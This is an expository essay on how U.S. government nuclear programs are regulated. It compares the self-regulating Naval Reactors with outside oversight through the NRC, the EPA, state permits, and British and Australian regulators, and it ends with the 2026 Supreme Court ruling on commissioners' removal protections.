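Naval Reactors publishes yearly figures on its ships and on the radiation its people receive. The fleet and dose figures below come from *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). The totals for reactors and reactor-years come from a military news item, DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, and the mileage comes from the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, and a rem is a unit of radiation dose.

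| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered ships at the end of 2025 | 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers, 3 moored training ships |
| Reactors operated since the program began | 273 |
| Reactor-years | More than 7,700 |
| Distance traveled on nuclear power | More than 179 million miles |
| Average dose in 2025, shipyard workers | 0.009 rem |
| Average dose in 2025, fleet personnel | 0.006 rem |
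| Highest dose to anyone in any year since 1980 | No more than 2 rem |
| Federal limit for workers | 5 rem a year |

The combined dose to everyone in the program was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now operates 17 percent more nuclear-powered ships. Naval Reactors adopted the limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before the federal government made it the general rule. A program that regulates itself can evidently be stricter than outside regulators, but it can also relax its rules without asking anyone. In 2022 Naval Reactors dropped its limit of 3 rem per quarter because it thought tight local controls made the limit unnecessary. The change was probably harmless, since nobody had received more than 2 rem in a year for decades and the NRC's rules have no quarterly limit either.

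The environmental record is also very good. Since 1971, the whole fleet and its bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). This is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot.

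Nearly all of these numbers come from the program itself, but outsiders have checked parts of them. The EPA surveyed American harbors and got results consistent with the Navy's. Researchers at Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins have studied the health of submariners and shipyard workers, most recently in a 2022 study of more than 370,000 shipyard workers. None of the studies linked the program's radiation to cancer.

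Naval reactors have run for 7,700 reactor-years without a serious accident, which is strong evidence that they are quite safe but not enough to show that they are extraordinarily safe. If serious accidents happen independently at a steady rate, this record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate higher than about one in 2,600 reactor-years. A program with a true rate of one in 5,000 reactor-years would still have roughly a one in five chance of getting this far without an accident.

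### Thresher and Scorpion

The Navy has lost two nuclear-powered submarines, both in the Atlantic. USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, and USS *Scorpion* in May 1968 with 99.

Navy expeditions returned to the wrecks several times, most recently in 1998, and found no sign that radioactive material had escaped from the reactor fuel. They did find low levels of cobalt-60 from the reactors' cooling systems in the sediment, but the highest reading was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. The surveys support the program's claim that its fuel can survive the loss of a ship.

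They don't show why the ships sank. The Navy never established what happened to *Scorpion*. After an inquiry into *Thresher*, it concluded that a pipe in the engine room had probably burst and that the flooding had led the reactor to shut down. The submarine then lacked the power to drive itself to the surface, and its crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough. An automatic shutdown is a safety feature, not a reactor failure in the usual sense. It would protect people near a power station, but it may have helped to kill *Thresher*'s crew. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

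*Thresher* gives Rickover's argument some support, because a regulator concerned only with damage to the reactor might have insisted on a slow, careful restart. It also shows how narrow the claim of "no reactor accident" is. After the loss, the Navy created a separate program, SUBSAFE, to ensure that submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that a part of the Navy other than Naval Reactors sets SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Rickover's single responsible person was therefore never responsible for the whole submarine.

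### What the Columbia board wanted NASA to copy

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them. In its report that August, the accident board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, cited Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as examples of how to manage dangerous technology. The board praised Naval Reactors for encouraging minority opinions, keeping its technical knowledge and training people on past mistakes.

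NASA began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, before the accident. NASA (2003) found that critical decisions at Naval Reactors needed the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the program manager. When nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers were supposed to seek out objections. The program ran a course on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, and NASA's team attended it. Naval Reactors had no separate safety office, because its engineers treated safety as part of their ordinary work.

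But neither the board nor NASA's team recommended simply copying this structure. The board wanted an independent engineering authority at NASA to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. This authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, whereas the director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both. NASA's team likewise suggested strengthening the agency's independent safety organizations. They seem to have thought that NASA needed an outside check because its engineers did not yet have the authority that Rickover's had.

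In October 2003 the House Committee on Science examined these models with witnesses from several of the organizations, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. In *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, Bowman (2003), then the director of Naval Reactors, credited his program's success to clear, central authority and personal responsibility. But he warned that an organization could not acquire such a culture overnight or by issuing directives.

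### Does the structure explain the record?

Naval reactors have some natural advantages. They are small and fairly simple, and since the 1950s the Navy has used only one basic type in its warships, cooled by pressurized water. It tried liquid metal as a coolant in an early submarine, *Seawolf*, but gave it up. The designs still vary, though, and by 2003 the program had developed 27 of them for 210 ships. Warship reactors also have to survive battle shock and change power much faster than reactors in power stations do.

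Small size and military secrecy have not kept reactors safe elsewhere. In January 1961 an accident at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators. The Soviet navy had several serious accidents with submarine reactors, including an explosion during refueling near Vladivostok in 1985 that killed ten people. These accidents make it unlikely that small military reactors are safe no matter who runs them, but the programs differed from Rickover's in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of his structure.

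The crews probably matter a lot. The Navy selects its operators carefully and gives them about a year of nuclear training, half of it at a working reactor, before they join a ship. Houston still personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did. The quality of the crews is only partly a rival explanation, because the executive order lets the director insist on it. An agency that adopted the order's wording without a similar supply of recruits would probably get much less from it. The selection is not foolproof. In 2014 the Navy removed 34 sailors from the nuclear program for cheating on qualification tests at its training site in South Carolina.

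Money has helped too. The program's two main laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people, many times the DNFSB's staff. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests $195 million for regulation, compliance and protection at the naval laboratories alone. Still, the program has not been able to buy everything it needs. Houston told Congress that many important buildings date from the late 1940s, and he put the program's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion.

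Secrecy could make the Navy's safety record look better than it is by hiding failures. A large release of radioactivity would be hard to hide, because American nuclear ships visit more than 150 foreign ports and other agencies have tested harbors at home. A near miss in the middle of the ocean would be much easier to hide. The claim that there have been no major accidents therefore deserves more confidence than any claim about how often the Navy has come close to one.

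Selection is also a problem, because people study Naval Reactors for its success. The AEC and DOE regulated themselves too, and did much worse. Rickover believed that no single element of his program explained its results, because each depended on all the others. He told Congress about an admiral with failing conventional ships who had asked for a copy of one of Rickover's procedures and found that it did not help. Concentrated authority probably contributed to the Navy's record by letting engineers insist on sound designs and good crews, but the evidence does not show that another program could get similar results by giving one official the same powers.

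### Safety and the need for working ships

The obvious objection to this model is that the director is also responsible for giving the Navy working ships. The program says it exists to provide "the most capable warships in the world". *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000) describes the program's principal mission as supplying militarily effective reactors and ensuring their safe, reliable and long-lived operation. A director who keeps submarines in port for repairs may look like a failure to the fleet, even if the decision is right every time.

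Defenders of the program reply that a reactor accident would end it. Sailors live close to the reactor and depend on it for air and water as well as propulsion. After an accident, foreign governments could close their ports to American nuclear ships, which make up nearly half of the Navy's major warships. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, its founders understood from the beginning that environmental safety would be key to the ships' acceptance at home and abroad.

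The AEC had made a similar argument about civilian reactors. It is more convincing for the Navy, because a reactor's operators would be among the first victims of an accident. But it is easy to overstate. The Soviet navy kept its nuclear submarines after its accidents, and the United States could hardly give up its own missile submarines, which carry much of its nuclear deterrent. The fear of an accident may also matter less in wartime, when keeping a ship in port could lead to deaths too.

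The Navy's plans may soon test the director's independence. In May 2026 the Chief of Naval Operations backed nuclear power for the planned Trump-class battleships and called giving up nuclear-powered surface combatants one of the Navy's worst decisions (Trevithick, 2026, *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's "Largest Mistakes"*). If the Navy builds the battleships with nuclear power, the director will have to supply the reactors and judge their safety while reporting to the Chief of Naval Operations.

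## Outside regulators with binding power over government nuclear sites

DOE lacked the kind of safety record that Naval Reactors could cite against outside regulation. In the mid-1990s, DOE's leaders agreed to let outside agencies regulate nuclear safety at its sites, but they abandoned the plan within four years. Outside regulators still have binding power over parts of the government's nuclear work, mainly its waste, and two American allies have gone further than the United States in granting such power.

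### The 1995 committee's case

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that DOE would seek outside regulation of worker safety. A bill introduced the next year would have required an NRC license for every new DOE nuclear facility, but it did not pass. In January 1995 DOE set up an advisory committee to consider whether outside agencies should regulate nuclear safety at both its new and existing facilities. The committee's two chairmen were former heads of agencies that might take over: John Ahearne of the NRC and Gerard Scannell of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law.

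The committee reported in December 1995. According to *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, the committee considered the widespread contamination of DOE's sites and the immense cost of cleaning it up "clear evidence" that self-regulation had failed. It also found that DOE had used secrecy to shield itself from public scrutiny. It therefore wanted outsiders to regulate "essentially all aspects of safety" at DOE's nuclear facilities, with no general exception for weapons work. Thomas Grumbly (1996), DOE's acting under secretary, told the DNFSB that the committee wanted existing agencies to do this rather than a new one.

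DOE was the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from both the NRC and OSHA (GAO, *Department of Energy*, 2002). Private contractors ran most of its plants and laboratories, and some already followed both regulators' rules at their own sites. The committee was only asking contractors to follow the same rules when they worked for the government.

Its members found it harder to agree on the details. One participant wrote to the chairmen that the discussions had shown "considerable diversity of ideas as to fixes" (letter in the files of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 1995). The final report left open whether the NRC or a restructured DNFSB should regulate the safety of the plants themselves.

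O'Leary received the report on January 19, 1996, and immediately formed a task force under Grumbly to plan the change. By the end of the year DOE had endorsed a ten-year timetable for giving up self-regulation. Its working group expected outside regulation to improve safety, remove the conflict of interest and win public trust. The job would have been enormous, because DOE had about 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 sites in 13 states. Its defense and cleanup programs paid for 80 percent of them.

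### The pilot reviews

O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, was more cautious and wanted to try outside regulation before asking Congress for a law. In November 1997 DOE and the NRC signed an agreement on "simulated regulation", in which NRC staff would compare selected facilities with the standards they thought appropriate but could not enforce them. The program covered three facilities. It was supposed to last two years and cover six to eight, according to the transcript of a March 1999 NRC meeting.

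The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a spent fuel basin at Savannah River. The reviews ran from October 1997 to January 1999, according to the NRC's *Task Force Report Says NRC Regulatory Structure Adequate for Oversight* (1999). The NRC concluded that it could license Berkeley and the Oak Ridge center immediately. Savannah River would need some changes first, but the reviewers found no safety problem there that required prompt action.

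OSHA took part at Berkeley and Oak Ridge and found more to criticize. At Oak Ridge it counted 75 violations, 54 of them serious and two needing immediate correction. It calculated that a private company would have owed $75,000 in fines at Oak Ridge and $58,000 at Berkeley. OSHA officials said they would expect similar results at commercial sites of the same size, so DOE's laboratories were probably about as safe to work in as those sites.

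DOE and the NRC disagreed so strongly about cost that they wrote separate reports instead of the joint one they had planned. Jones gives both sets of estimates.

| Cost of NRC regulation at the three pilot sites | DOE's estimate | NRC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost of the change | $7 million to $23 million | About $2 million |
| Yearly inspections | $2 million to $4 million | Less than $1 million |

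DOE added that Berkeley alone could cost up to $75 million more if the NRC enforced its rules strictly. GAO traced this number to a 1992 laboratory report on dismantling two disused accelerators. The laboratory had always planned to dismantle them and now expected to pay about half as much, and the NRC had said it would probably let the laboratory delay the work. DOE also counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge that the NRC had said it would probably not require.

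### Why DOE withdrew

In February 1999 Bill Richardson, the third energy secretary to deal with outside regulation, told Congress that DOE would not propose a law after all. He wrote that many of the expected benefits "have not been demonstrated" and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them. He cited open questions about licensing and how far DOE could upgrade old buildings. In a second letter in March, he added that DOE and the NRC disagreed about how much outside regulation would improve safety and how many exemptions DOE's facilities should get.

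Richardson's cost figures were weak, but he had better grounds for caution than they suggest. The pilot sites contained no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated facilities, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (May 1998). The NRC thought it could regulate Berkeley with about a fifth of one employee's time, but that estimate is a poor guide to the cost of regulating a plutonium plant. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, her July 1999 testimony, NRC chairman Dicus conceded that the agency might have to revise its rules for buried waste and contaminated buildings. She also warned that the NRC's staff was at its smallest in 20 years, so taking on DOE without more money could make civilian reactors less safe.

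The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) reported a separate objection from the defense and energy secretaries and the directors of DOE's laboratories, who had all said that significant delay to the weapons program could have serious consequences for national security. The pilots could not test this claim because DOE had excluded its defense sites.

Congress considered external regulation for a few more years. In March 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2000) testified on the proposed External Regulation of the Department of Energy Act and repeated that it could regulate DOE if Congress wanted. The bill did not become law. In 2001 congressional negotiators told DOE to prepare a plan for just its ten science laboratories, due on May 31, 2002. DOE missed the deadline and said it needed another six to nine months of study.

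By then, the contractors running six of the ten laboratories had told GAO in interviews that they supported outside regulation if DOE cut back its own supervision. Those in charge of the five largest thought they could reduce or redirect up to 30 percent of their safety staff. The NRC estimated that regulating all ten would eventually take 22 employees and $4.5 million a year. But these were the easiest sites to regulate, and the savings depended on DOE giving up work that its field offices were used to doing. Congress never passed the necessary law.

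The episode also shows that a department's promise to accept a regulator does little to bind it without legislation. Three secretaries in six years held three different positions. Each could drop the predecessor's policy with a letter, because O'Leary's endorsement had not given the NRC any power that only Congress could take away.

### The sites Congress put under the NRC

Section 202 of the 1974 act does give the NRC such power over a few of DOE's facilities, including demonstration reactors and storage sites for high-level waste (mostly spent fuel and the residue from reprocessing it). According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §5842*, the section also covers plants where DOE's contractors make mixed plutonium and uranium fuel for commercial reactors.

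The section covers a facility for DOE's own high-level waste only if the facility's authorized purpose is long-term storage. In the 1970s an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued to make the NRC license new waste tanks at Hanford and Savannah River. A federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that the tanks did not meet this condition, so DOE and its predecessors did not need a license to fill them. Much of the waste nevertheless stayed in tanks for decades.

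Where the section does apply, the NRC has licensed DOE without much trouble. In March 1999 it gave DOE a license to store the damaged fuel from Three Mile Island at the Idaho laboratory. In 2005 it authorized construction of a plant at Savannah River to turn surplus weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide reactor fuel. DOE cancelled the half-built plant in 2018 because of its cost. The project still shows that a civilian regulator can review work with weapons plutonium on a weapons site.

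### Yucca Mountain

The largest government project to need an NRC license is a repository for high-level waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set out the steps for choosing a site, and in 1987 Congress told DOE to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevada formally objected in 2002, as the act allowed, and Congress overruled it. DOE applied for permission to build in June 2008, after more than two decades of work and more than $10 billion in spending.

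The act gave the NRC three years, or four if it explained the delay, to approve or reject the application. The Obama administration then decided against the repository, and in March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw the application "with prejudice", meaning that DOE could never refile it. Energy Secretary Steven Chu called the project "not a workable option" but did not say that the site was unsafe or the application flawed.

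On June 29, 2010, three administrative judges of the NRC refused to let DOE withdraw its application (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, *Memorandum and Order*, 2010). They reasoned that under the 1982 act, the secretary "shall submit" an application and the NRC "shall consider" it and issue a final decision. Congress had expressly allowed DOE to stop while it was still studying the site, but not at the later stage. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave it broad authority to change its policy. The judges replied that the 1982 act was later and more specific, and that Congress had not set up such an elaborate procedure only to let one secretary "single-handedly derail" it.

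A safety regulator normally stops an applicant from going ahead with a project, but the NRC's judges were stopping DOE from giving one up. Still, they had told a cabinet secretary that he could not do what he and the President wanted, because the law had given the decision to someone else.

Their ruling had little immediate effect. DOE's critics and supporters took the question to the five commissioners, one of whom had recused himself. The other four split evenly, which left the refusal in place, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2011). But in the same order, issued that September, the commission told the judges to finish their work by the end of the month because of "budgetary limitations". Congress provided no money for the review in the next fiscal year or afterwards. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC terminates Yucca Mountain proceeding* blames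 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who it says had already halted the review on his own authority. Jaczko had once worked for Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, the project's most powerful opponent.

Washington State and South Carolina, which were storing nuclear waste that might have gone to Nevada, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to intervene. The court gave Congress a year to clarify its wishes, but Congress did nothing. On August 13, 2013, the judges granted a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a clear legal duty. Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2013), in *In re Aiken Cnty*, wrote that the NRC was "simply flouting the law". He reasoned that presidents and agencies could decline to follow a statute on constitutional grounds or for lack of money, but not because they disagreed with the policy. The NRC still had at least $11.1 million for the review.

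The D.C. Circuit decided *In re* (2013) by a vote of two to one. Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought too little money remained to accomplish anything useful. He compared the order to making the NRC unpack its boxes and then repack them.

Garland was right that the money would run out before the NRC could decide, though it paid for more than he expected. In January 2015 the NRC's staff finished its safety report and found that the application met the technical requirements. But the staff recommended against authorizing construction until DOE obtained the rest of the land and water rights it needed. The judges still have about 300 disputed issues to hear before the commission can rule, according to the NRC's *Licensing Yucca Mountain*.

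The hearing has been on hold since September 30, 2011, and DOE cannot lawfully build the repository without a decision. Congress could restart the process by funding it. The first Trump administration requested the money in three successive budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but Congress never provided it. The White House has since lost interest too. In January 2026 the administration was asking states to volunteer for nuclear sites that could include waste disposal, which the Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects (2026) welcomed. In August, Portuondo (2026) reported in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* on a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently.

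The license requirement has held even though the regulator stopped working, but the case shows the weakness of regulators that depend on annual funding. Neither the act's deadline nor the court's order could make the NRC finish, and without funding a regulator could not have approved or refused a government project, whichever it wanted to do.

### A repository that needed the EPA's approval

DOE has opened only one deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste from weapons work, such as tools and clothing contaminated with plutonium. DOE had planned to open it in 1988 without an outside license. In 1991, when DOE tried to begin tests with real waste, New Mexico sued, and a federal judge blocked the tests because the Interior Department had not lawfully transferred the land.

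DOE therefore needed Congress to give it the land, and Congress attached conditions. The WIPP Land Withdrawal Act, signed in October 1992, forbade DOE to dispose of waste there until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified that the repository met the agency's standards for containing radioactivity for 10,000 years. DOE applied in October 1996, and the EPA certified the repository in May 1998. The first waste shipment arrived in March 1999, more than a decade after the planned opening, although lawsuits and technical problems had caused much of the delay.

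DOE has to show every five years that the repository still complies, and the EPA can modify, suspend or revoke the certificate under its own rules. The EPA also has to approve how each DOE site identifies its waste before that site may ship any. At first it approved only some waste from Los Alamos. The energy secretary cannot overrule these decisions, though DOE can challenge them in court and Congress can change the law.

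This is a closer example than Yucca Mountain of a civilian agency delaying a defense program and then letting it proceed. It also suggests why DOE accepted the arrangement. Weapons plants could keep working for a while without the repository because DOE could store the waste where it was, so a veto over waste disposal put much less pressure on the weapons program than a veto over a plutonium plant would have.

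### State permits and fines

New Mexico also has power over the same repository through the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. The law lets states run their own permit systems, and its rules apply to both federal and private sites. The rules exclude most radioactive material, which the Atomic Energy Act leaves to the federal government. But DOE's radioactive waste often contains toxic chemicals too, and states may regulate the chemical hazards of this "mixed waste".

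Ohio sued DOE over pollution from the uranium plant at Fernald, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws, because Congress had not clearly allowed it. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal agencies under the hazardous waste law. The act also made DOE write plans for treating its mixed waste and submit them for approval, usually to the state concerned.

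New Mexico used these powers after an accident in February 2014. A drum that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong kind of absorbent, an organic cat litter, burst underground and released radioactivity. DOE stopped accepting waste at the repository and did not resume disposal until January 2017. New Mexico's regulators issued orders about the cleanup, and DOE could not restart disposal until they were satisfied. They also proposed fines of about $54 million against DOE and its contractors.

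DOE settled by agreeing to spend more than $70 million on roads, water systems and other projects in New Mexico. This money left the federal government and paid for things DOE's critics wanted, so DOE probably minded the penalty more than it would have minded a fine from the NRC.

State regulators are also independent of the President in a way that no federal agency is. New Mexico's environment secretary answers to the governor, and the President cannot dismiss either of them. The President can, however, exempt a federal site from the hazardous waste law if doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts up to a year, but the President can renew it. The President must report exemptions to Congress.

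In 1995 President Bill Clinton used this power for an Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51. Former workers had sued over the burning of toxic waste in open pits. Clinton exempted the site from any requirement in these laws to disclose classified information, and presidents have kept renewing the exemption. The law gives states real power over government sites, but the President can exempt the most secret ones. The President has to report the exemption to Congress but doesn't need anyone's approval.

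### Idaho and the Navy's spent fuel

Idaho has interrupted the work of Naval Reactors, which no NRC or DNFSB official has done. The Navy sends its spent fuel by rail to the Idaho National Laboratory, where engineers examine and then store it. Governor Cecil Andrus had long complained that the government was turning his state into a permanent nuclear dump. He had already turned back a shipment of DOE waste in 1988.

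On June 28, 1993, a federal judge barred new shipments of spent fuel to the Idaho site, including the Navy's, until DOE completed a full study of their environmental effects. The ruling rested on the National Environmental Policy Act, the same law the AEC had been found to violate in the Calvert Cliffs case. The judge did not find naval fuel unsafe, and the order did not restrict the reactors themselves. But ships coming in for refueling needed somewhere to send their spent fuel, and the Navy warned that shipyard work would soon back up.

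Within weeks Idaho agreed to let in a limited number of naval shipments that the government considered essential to national security, but otherwise the ban largely held for more than two years. DOE finished its study in spring 1995, but Andrus's successor, Phil Batt, challenged it in court. The two sides settled that October, and the judge made the settlement a court order.

Under the settlement, the Navy may send up to 575 shipments of spent fuel to Idaho by 2035. In return, the government promised to remove all the spent fuel covered by the settlement from Idaho by January 1, 2035, and to pay the state $60,000 for each day it is late. Idaho can also block further shipments if DOE misses other deadlines. A later amendment lets the Navy keep a limited amount of recently arrived fuel in Idaho after 2035.

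Idaho has used this right. DOE failed to finish treating about 900,000 gallons of liquid radioactive waste by the end of 2012, so the state would not let it bring in small amounts of commercial spent fuel for research. In 2019 Idaho agreed to let some in, on the condition that DOE first get its long-delayed treatment plant working. The plant began treating waste in 2023. Naval shipments continued throughout because the Navy was meeting its own commitments.

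Neither the energy secretary nor the Navy can cancel the settlement. They could ask Idaho to change it or the court to relax it, and Congress could override it by law. In that sense it is a stronger restraint than anything in the executive order on Naval Reactors. Its weakness is that Idaho was bargaining over waste. A state more worried about the government's reactors would have had no permit to withhold. The 2035 deadline also assumes that the fuel will have somewhere to go, but the planned repository at Yucca Mountain never opened.

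### Britain licenses its weapons factory

Britain has done what DOE's committee recommended in 1995, at least for the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the company that designs and builds its nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. Until the 1990s the Ministry of Defence ran the sites and supervised their safety itself. After Parliament allowed a private contractor to take over, the government brought the sites under ordinary nuclear licensing in 1997. The civilian regulator that licenses Britain's nuclear power stations, now called the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also licenses AWE.

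British officials told GAO in 2002 that the change had made the sites safer, increased public trust and left workers freer to raise concerns. They had an interest in saying so, but the example weakens the objection that weapons work cannot be done under civilian licensing. Britain completed much of the change within two years, while DOE had wanted ten years to plan and carry out its own.

Under an agreement with the ministry, the Office for Nuclear Regulation may not use its license conditions to affect the design of a nuclear weapon. In practice, this exclusion begins when workers on the assembly line bring the explosives close to the plutonium or uranium, and lasts until workers separate them again. It also covers experiments that combine the two. The regulator has promised not to ask for changes to a weapon's materials or for design information that has no bearing on radiation safety.

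Despite the exclusion, the regulator still inspects the sites under general safety law and may investigate any accident on them. It can make comments that touch on the design, and the ministry must ensure that AWE considers them carefully. A separate office inside the ministry, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, oversees the parts that the civilian regulator may not. It also regulates the naval bases and submarine reactors, which need no civilian license because the Crown runs them or because the reactor is part of a vessel.

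Britain therefore divides regulation according to who operates a site and what work is done there. AWE needed a license because it was a contractor, and it kept it in 2021 when the ministry took the company back into public ownership. By contrast, the American exemption for DOE's contractors frees private companies from NRC regulation when they work for the government.

The ministry accepts that the regulator can issue licenses and approvals to AWE "without reference to MOD". AWE needed the regulator's agreement before it could begin even nonradioactive testing of its new warhead assembly building at Burghfield, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Agreement to proceed with inactive commissioning of the Project Mensa* (2021). The building was by then several years late, but blaming the regulator for most of the delay would be unfair, because Britain's National Audit Office had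 attributed much of it to starting construction before the design was mature.

The regulator can also act on buildings already in use. In 2012 AWE found corroded steelwork in a building at Aldermaston where it makes enriched uranium parts, and halted normal work there. The regulator then served a formal notice giving AWE until the end of 2013 to fix the problem. The regulator also brought a case against AWE over an electrical accident that could have badly burned a worker, and in 2018 a court fined AWE £1 million. These interventions are modest, but the DNFSB has never done anything comparable at DOE's weapons plants.

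Ministers keep some ways around the regulator. The defence secretary can exempt defence work from parts of the radiation rules on national security grounds. The ministry must normally tell the regulator first and let it comment, although urgent operations may not leave time for this. The Energy Act 2013 also lets ministers direct the regulator, but restricts their use of this power in particular cases. Britain's government is also changing nuclear regulation more broadly. In March 2026 it committed to all 47 recommendations of an official review, some of which affect site licensing, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

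### Australia's new naval regulator

Australia has had to create a regulator for naval reactors before it has any. It plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines in the 2030s under the 2021 AUKUS agreement with Britain and the United States. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act 2024 established the regulator, which began work in late 2025. It licenses the bases and shipyards as well as the submarines, and operating without a license is an offense. Unlike Rickover's successors, its head is not responsible for designing or delivering reactors.

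The regulator is separate from the navy's chain of command and from the agency buying the submarines, but it is part of the defense portfolio. The existing civilian radiation regulator answers to the health minister, and critics told a Senate inquiry that the new regulator should not answer to the minister who wants the submarines. The government replied that it would need access to secret American and British technology, and that this is easier to arrange within defense.

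The defense minister can also give the regulator written directions. The act reserves this power for national security and emergencies, so the minister may not use it just because a license is taking too long. But a minister under pressure to get a submarine to sea could easily come to see a delay as a threat to national security, and the regulator is too new to have shown how it would respond. It has not yet faced a dispute over an Australian submarine, because the first is not due until the early 2030s.

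## Whether a federal regulator can refuse the President

Ministers in Britain and Australia can direct their nuclear regulators, within limits set by law. Congress safeguarded American regulatory commissions differently, by letting the President pick the commissioners but not dismiss them over a disagreement. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) this protection, and its reasoning almost certainly covers the NRC.

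This ruling supports doubts that any federal body could veto a President's own project, because any argument for such a veto must now rely on something other than the job security of the body's members.

### Why commissioners seemed independent

The NRC's five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The 1974 act lets the President remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress first used these words in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and again in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission. The theory behind limiting removal is that officials who could be fired for an unwelcome decision will have that in mind when they make it.

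In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Court had held nine years earlier that a President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, but it distinguished the FTC by calling the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress then created dozens of commissions on the same pattern.

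### What the Court decided about the FTC

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any fault. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

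Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. He reasoned that a President needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that they answer to the President only if the President can dismiss them. In his view, the First Congress had accepted this in 1789 when it created the first departments. The FTC writes binding rules, enforces them through its own hearings, and sues companies for penalties. Roberts considered all of this executive work, so the President could fire Slaughter at will.

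The Court left several questions open, including the position of lower-ranking officials and of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also accepted that some federal bodies have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress may therefore still be able to limit the President's power to dismiss members of a board that only investigates and recommends, as the DNFSB does, but probably not members of a body that can refuse a license. Protection from dismissal also does little for a board if the President leaves its seats empty.

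### What follows for the NRC

The Court did not rule on the NRC, but the NRC, like the FTC, writes binding rules, holds hearings and imposes fines. The three dissenters named it among the agencies that the decision would probably bring under the President's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now likely remove members of dozens of commissions without cause.

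Roberts's reasoning would probably also apply to a body that regulated only a government program, although he wrote mostly about agencies that enforce laws against private parties. Giving binding orders to other federal officials looks even more like the President's own job than fining a company does.

The ruling leaves the NRC's powers in place. Roberts noted that the Court usually strikes out an invalid removal clause and keeps the rest of the law. A utility therefore still needs a license, and a President who wants a reactor approved still needs commissioners who will vote for it.

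But the other features of a commission now protect it less. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, pointed out that a President can defeat a rule about party balance by firing everyone from the other party. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled, both Republicans. A fixed term also now sets only the longest a member can serve, as it already did for the director of Naval Reactors.

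### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud.

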